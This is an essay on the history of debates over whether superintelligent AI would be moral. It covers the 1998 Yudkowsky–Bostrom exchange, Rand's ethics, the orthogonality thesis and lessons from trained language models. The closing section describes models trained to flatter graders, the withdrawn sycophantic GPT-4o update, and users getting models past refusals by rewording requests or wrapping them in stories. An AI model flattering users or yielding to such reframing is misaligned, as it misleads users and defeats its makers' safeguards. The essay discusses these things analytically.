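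Some discussed minds that would do whatever was objectively right. In September 2000 a member called xgl attributed an idea of this kind to Yudkowsky: if such a mind did anything at all, it would be because that was the right thing to do. Christian Weisgerber pointed out that this assumed objective ethics existed. xgl then amended the claim to say that the mind would act because doing so was objectively right "or because it had nothing better to do". Neither mentioned Rand, and the amendment suggests that xgl wasn't relying on a proof like hers.

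Schoon's 2003 proposal has more in common with Rand's method. He preferred an AI that understood where its values came from, so that it could work them out again from basic principles and facts about people and the world. If programmers simply fixed the values in place, he thought, somebody might tamper with them. Rand also thought that people who understood the reasons for their values would hold them more securely. But Schoon wanted the AI to start from what is good for human beings, and he expected its designers to make sure it did.

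## Why did the expectation of moral superintelligence lose support?

By 2003, when Schoon made his proposal, even people who hoped for a wise machine expected its designers to settle some moral questions themselves. Yudkowsky had adopted this view only recently. In 1998, when he was nineteen, he had argued on the extropians list that designers should leave morality to the superintelligence. His main opponent was Nick Bostrom, then twenty-five and at the London School of Economics, who already had most of the objections that later persuaded other people.

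### The exchange of December 1998

The thread was about the Singularity, the extropians' name for the arrival of minds more intelligent than humans. Paul Hughes, a member, had said that if he had to choose between logic and survival, he would always choose survival. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 2 December that people who make survival their first priority may feel cagey and selfish, but are only embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought human goals stand for something real, much as what people see usually corresponds to physical objects, so having the wrong goal was like hallucinating.

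Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because he assumed that moral questions have real answers that don't depend on what anybody thinks, and that nobody yet knows those answers. He told another member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, that there was "no way of knowing whether life is good or bad", but that it would be good without qualification for a superintelligence to find out and act on the result.

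On 4 December Bostrom attacked the second assumption. People may not know the moral facts in detail, he said, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people know a few things like that, they may also know that it would be good for those now alive to survive the Singularity. He felt fairly sure that if waiting one year would greatly improve everyone's chances, waiting would be right. A week later he added that he wasn't claiming that ethics has objective truths, only that if it does, the wrongness of such torture is one of them.

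Yudkowsky was not certain even about the torture example. He gave at least a 90% probability that torture for fun is "not right", and said that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer, but he thought pain might be morally neutral while the torturer's joy counted for something. He feared that humanity would wipe itself out during a one-year wait. He also argued that if human survival really mattered, a superintelligence would follow the same reasoning and protect people, so he asked why not leave the moral obligations to it. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but he saw no way to find out except by trying it.

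Bostrom replied that he wasn't at all certain a superintelligent being would be moral, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognize good and bad, but whether it is motivated to act on what it recognizes "is a different question". He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and tie them to a moral system that puts a high value on human survival.

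On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought the programmers should make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set, because he worried that they would get the set wrong. If they told a machine to preserve human life but defined "human" too rigidly, it might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom, because anyone who changed that much would no longer fit the definition. He thought a machine's early mistakes might cancel out if it was looking for the truth, but he expected them to grow if it was carrying out somebody's guesses.

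Bostrom (1998) thought this risk was slim and that careful design could reduce it, for instance by including a clause that let human beings overrule the machine's other laws by a democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom proposed climbing into the driver's seat while the truck was still moving slowly. When another member, John Clark, said that nobody can outsmart something vastly more intelligent, Bostrom agreed that coercion was the wrong approach. He proposed choosing the machine's values so that it wouldn't want to hurt anyone and would need no coercion, just as a town where nobody wants to commit crimes needs no police.

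Yudkowsky was right that a small mistake in a fixed rule could be disastrous. Bostrom's democratic clause doesn't entirely remove that danger, because the machine would still have to decide who counts as a human being and what counts as a fair vote. But Yudkowsky's alternative had the same weakness. Somebody has to give a machine the goal of finding correct moral answers and living by them, so he would still have been building in a moral drive, though a very abstract one.

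### How this differed from Rand

Yudkowsky and Rand both thought that morality is a matter of fact and that reason can discover it, so it is easy to take his early view for a version of hers. But Rand believed she knew what morality requires. She could list the virtues and explain what each one does for a person's life. In January 1999 Yudkowsky set out the three rules of a philosophy he called Externalism, and the second rule was that he didn't know what the objective morality is "and neither do you". (This has nothing to do with externalism about moral motivation. Yudkowsky took it for granted that a superintelligence would be moved by what it judged right.)

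Yudkowsky's first rule was that "what should I do now" is the same kind of question as what a particle weighs. His third was that human instincts can't influence the answer, so it is probably as strange as quantum physics. Rand would have liked his contempt for whims, but she could hardly have accepted the rest. In her ethics, the good is always good for some living thing, and a person can start to learn about it from her own hunger. Morality as Yudkowsky described it might have no connection with hunger or survival. In another message from the same day, he called it an unknown physical object that "motivates superintelligences" and said that, for all anyone knew, it might be an exotic knot of energy.

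Rand also regarded independent thinking as a virtue, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to hand his moral judgment over to a machine as soon as one existed.

Yudkowsky also didn't expect the correct values to be good for people. Bostrom had written that people would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to them, whether or not this was moral. Yudkowsky answered that doing so would be as immoral as torturing children to death. In a passage Hughes quoted, Yudkowsky said he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself, but was willing to accept that extermination "may be the ethically correct thing to do". A month later he wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them", and added that he didn't expect the machines to treat him any better for it.

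Yudkowsky, the most prominent extropian who expected superintelligences to be moral, did not expect them to be benevolent. The member who wrote in 1996 that robots would reason their way into benevolence, if Rand was right, had conflated morality with benevolence. Rand's theory offers a reason to connect them, since she thought that the interests of rational beings don't conflict. Yudkowsky did not hold that view. He thought that people had to respect each other's wishes to get along, but he said that this applied to "any being short of superintelligence". That exception fits the calculation about unequal power, in which a strong enough AI no longer gains by cooperating.

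Bostrom replied that people should favor human survival because they want to survive, even if doing so were slightly immoral. He thought it was too much to ask them to engineer their own martyrdom. He also pointed out that the universe had plenty of room for a few inefficient humans, and that keeping them would be a wise "moral insurance policy" in case human life turned out to have great value. The insurance argument is good even on Yudkowsky's assumptions, because someone who has no idea what is valuable should be especially reluctant to destroy something he can't replace.

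### The argument behind Yudkowsky's early view

In 2008 Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of autobiographical posts. As a child he had heard adults say that being a good person takes wisdom, which is different from intelligence. He thought they were in denial, because he had used his intelligence to work out his code of ethics. It seemed to him to follow that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

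By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally worthless, so that possibility gives no reason to choose one action over another. People can therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if they think this unlikely. Since they don't know what the meaning is, they should build a superintelligence to find out.

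Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that life has a meaning. If it does, a superintelligence that discovers the meaning and acts on it is worth 100, and continuing without a superintelligence is worth 20. If it doesn't, everything is worth 0.

build: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

don't build: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2

With a 1% chance, the results would be 1 and 0.2, so building would still be five times better. The probability that life has a meaning does cancel out. But the figure of 100 is right only if the machine acts on what it discovers. Let *m* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it destroys everything of value. Building is then worth only 10*m*, which is more than 2 only if *m* is above 0.2. Bostrom had asked about *m*, which does not cancel out.

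Yudkowsky had overlooked *m* because of what he thought "should" meant. He recalled thinking of it as pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wrote that his mistake was to assume, without noticing, that an argument which compels every mind is the same thing as what people call "right". On that assumption, if a superintelligence didn't feel compelled to do anything, this would only prove that nothing was right, and the case would drop out along with the others. His argument therefore included, as a definition, a stronger form of internalism than nearly any contemporary philosopher defends.

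The young Yudkowsky had also found a way around the is-ought gap. He noticed that getting an "ought" from something that isn't an "ought" resembles the problem of how anything came to exist, if real things come only from other real things. Since things do exist, the second problem must have an answer, so perhaps the first does too. He grouped both with the problem of consciousness, decided that all three were too hard for humans, and guessed that the solution involved new physics. He and Rand both believed the gap could be closed, but Rand thought she had done it in a paragraph, while he thought it would take a superintelligence.

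He admits that his memory may not be exact, but his 1998 posts support the main points. In them he says that if there are no real answers, his "are as good as anyone's", and he expects superintelligences to follow whatever answers there are.

### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky gave up this view gradually. In 2000 he began to study how to put a morality into an AI, at first only as a precaution. He calls it a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless" in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*. Once he had the plan, he could admit a 10% chance that his original argument was wrong, and then a 20% chance, because being wrong no longer meant that the future was lost.

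In *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, Yudkowsky treats benevolence as something engineers have to design. He defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, by AIs that can make plans in the real world, including AIs far beyond the human level. One of the headings is "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Because an AI has no evolutionary past, it won't necessarily be selfish or kind.

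He kept part of his old hope that the machine would find the right answer for itself. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller could find out which side is safer and direct cars there, even if its programmers had backed the wrong party. He thought an ideal Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. But this works only because the controller already has the goal of preventing accidents. If its goal were to keep traffic moving as fast as possible, accident statistics wouldn't change that goal.

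Even in 2002 Yudkowsky thought that his 1997 plan might have worked. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates the final break to late that year, when he worked out what machines built from his early proposals would have done. LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts the essay, dates this last stage to 2003. He realized that "Nature could still kill you" even if you followed all the rules of science, had the best of intentions and were ahead of every rival project. He decided to stop saying he was ready to write the code.

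Yudkowsky explained the philosophical mistake more fully in *Could Anything Be Right?* in July 2008. In the 1998 debate he had written that the space of moral choices looked flat, with no way to test the value of any choice by experiment, and Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, had challenged him on this. He now realized that the machine would have had the same problem. If its builders know nothing about morality, they have no reason to think one program is more likely to discover it than any other. A more intelligent successor wouldn't help, because somebody has to write the program that writes the successor.

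Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who thinks that beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds isn't thinking about beavers at all, so he can't be wrong about them. Likewise, a person has to be right about some moral matters before he can be wrong about others. Yudkowsky now thought people should start from what they already accept, such as that joy is better than sorrow, and criticize it from there. He had in effect conceded Bostrom's first point, about torture, as well as his second, about motivation.

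The two later wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for a Cambridge handbook. Its last section discusses how to ensure that AIs more intelligent than humans use their intelligence for good, which suggests that they did not expect intelligence alone to guarantee this.

Not everyone followed Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Peter Voss still expected virtue to come with rationality. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom became two of the most influential writers on the dangers of AI, and many who took up the subject later learned it from their work.

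### What Yudkowsky's readers made of Rand

Rand had no part in this change of mind, as far as the posts show. In his December 2007 essay "Guardians of Ayn Rand", Yudkowsky asked how her admirers, who praised independent thought, had ended up with a closed system centered on her. He blamed their ever more extravagant praise, which she enjoyed too much to discourage, and the power it gave her over them. He also complained that she wrote about rationality without learning probability theory. Max More had made a similar criticism of Objectivists in 1994. Neither criticism affects the argument that values come from the needs of living things, which could be sound even if everyone who believed it had behaved badly.

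In 2009 a member of LessWrong, which had just grown out of the blog where Yudkowsky published his essays, suggested that Objectivism deserved a proper discussion, which it had not yet received. The site was devoted to rationality and many of its members feared that AI might wipe out humanity, and Rand had made reason and existence central to her philosophy. The member quoted her statement that what a living entity is determines what it ought to do, and asked exactly where she had gone wrong, so that others could avoid the same mistake.

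Other members voted the suggestion down. One had dearly loved *Atlas Shrugged* but thought Rand had nothing useful to teach the group. Another complained that she made pronouncements about human nature without asking what she would expect to see if she were wrong. A third said programming an AI with Objectivism would be a disaster, and doubted the program would even run, because Rand's terms were so poorly defined.

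The remark about programming is fair, because "Man's survival *qua* man" gives a programmer very little to work with, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it means. But the member had asked which step of Rand's argument fails, and none of these replies explained that. They are good evidence that by 2009 Rand had little standing among the people who worried most about AI, but they do little to show she was wrong.

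### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalized his 1998 point about motivation into the orthogonality thesis in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If intelligence and goals were the orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph, a possible mind could sit almost anywhere on it. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Making it more intelligent would give it better ways to count, but no reason to stop and do something more worthwhile.

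Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This is close to what Hume thought reason could do, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about reason. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them to act on them. A machine could still be superb at planning but lack whatever it takes to understand those facts fully.

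If "rational" means intelligent, the thesis contradicts the third step of the five-step argument for a benevolent machine, that a rational mind acts on what it discovers. The thesis is consistent with the first two steps, so values could still be facts about the needs of living things, and the sand-counting machine could know all of them. It also doesn't settle whether such facts make it wrong to prey on others, or whether preying on others would still be wrong for a very powerful mind. If "rational" is instead defined so that the third step must be true, the thesis implies that a superintelligence doesn't have to be rational.

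Yudkowsky has put the thesis more strongly. In 2016 he challenged the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, who was skeptical about the dangers of AI, to say which of several statements he rejected. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky said included the claims that "AIs are not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed with the claim about niceness and found the rest too full of jargon to judge, though he assumed that it all meant roughly the same thing. But the two claims differ. Someone who accepts moral internalism, the view that moral judgments always bring some motivation, can still expect a dangerous machine, because the motivation might be weak or the machine might never make the judgments. The claim that Caplan accepted without an argument is the weaker of the two, but it is enough to show that builders can't rely on intelligence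 alone to make an AI nice.

### The realist's reply

Moral realists can object that Bostrom defines intelligence too narrowly, as the ability to work out how to get what one wants. People also reason about what is worth wanting, and a mind that surpassed us at every other kind of thinking would presumably surpass us at this too. A machine that can prove theorems and understand black holes may well come to see that suffering is bad, and seeing this might change what it wants.

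Human history gives the realist some support. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who use contraception, campaign against factory farming and send money to strangers abroad. At least some changed their behavior because an argument convinced them. If reasoning could lead people away from what natural selection favored, perhaps it could also lead a machine away from an original goal of counting sand.

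But people had sympathy as well as arguments to go on. An argument against factory farming usually works by getting someone to extend to pigs the sympathy she already feels for dogs, and it isn't clear how such an argument would affect a mind that had never felt sympathy. The example of contraception shows that minds can drift away from the process that made them, but a machine could drift in a bad direction as easily as in a good one.

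Yudkowsky later raised a more troublesome objection, that no argument is universally compelling. For any argument that persuades one machine, an engineer could build a second machine that is identical except for a component that turns its "yes" into "no". A realist can reply that the engineer could do the same with arithmetic, and that this wouldn't make arithmetic a matter of taste. Some arguments probably do persuade nearly all minds that work well enough to get around in the world. For example, a mind that wants to live but concludes that it should drink something it knows is poisoned would soon die.

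A machine needs correct arithmetic to build bridges that stand up, whatever it wants the bridges for, but it can build good bridges while being indifferent to cruelty. Nothing pushes intelligent minds towards the right values unless wrong values also make them worse at getting what they want. Rand thought they do, because wrong values lead to self-destruction in the long run. That would be a good answer if her claims about predators were true of very powerful minds.

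The realist can still reasonably point out that Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and that a sand-counting superintelligence could be possible but very unlikely. To know how the minds that people actually build will turn out, we have to look at how people build them.

### Evidence from trained models

Developers train present-day language models rather than writing a list of goals into them. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the graders are people who want accurate answers but tend to give higher scores to answers that agree with them, training will reward flattery as well as accuracy. A model that gets better at reasoning may then also get better at predicting what its graders would like to hear.

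In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One episode doesn't show how a far more intelligent model would behave, but in this case a capable model behaved as its training rewarded, which wasn't what its makers had intended.

Anthropic's researchers have had some success in teaching models to behave well. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave a model a short list of written principles and had it use them to criticize and rewrite its own answers. They trained it on the rewritten answers, then rewarded it for answers that a model judged to fit the principles better. People who compared the results found it less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm. Anthropic has since published a longer statement of how Claude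 should act and why.

This mildly supports Rand and Schoon's view that values are more secure in a mind that understands the reasons for them, since the model could apply general principles to particular answers. But the model had these principles because people chose them and trained it on them, much as Bostrom had recommended in 1998, not because it was intelligent.

The success is also limited, because users have often got a model to answer a request it would normally refuse by rewording the request or presenting it as part of a story. The model may still know what is right in these cases, just as a person who is honest at work and lies at home presumably knows in both places what honesty is. That would suggest that knowing what is right isn't enough to make a model do it.

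This evidence counts against the general belief that intelligence brings good values with it, though only for the kind of model that companies now train. It doesn't count against Rand's theory, which is about living things that have to act to stay alive. Language models depend on engineers to keep them running, so by her definition they aren't alive and have no values. A Randian can deny that a model which flatters its users has made a moral mistake, but would also have to deny that a model trained to be less harmful has become virtuous. Her theory makes no predictions about these models, so the evidence can't refute it, and people can't use it to judge whether the models are safe.
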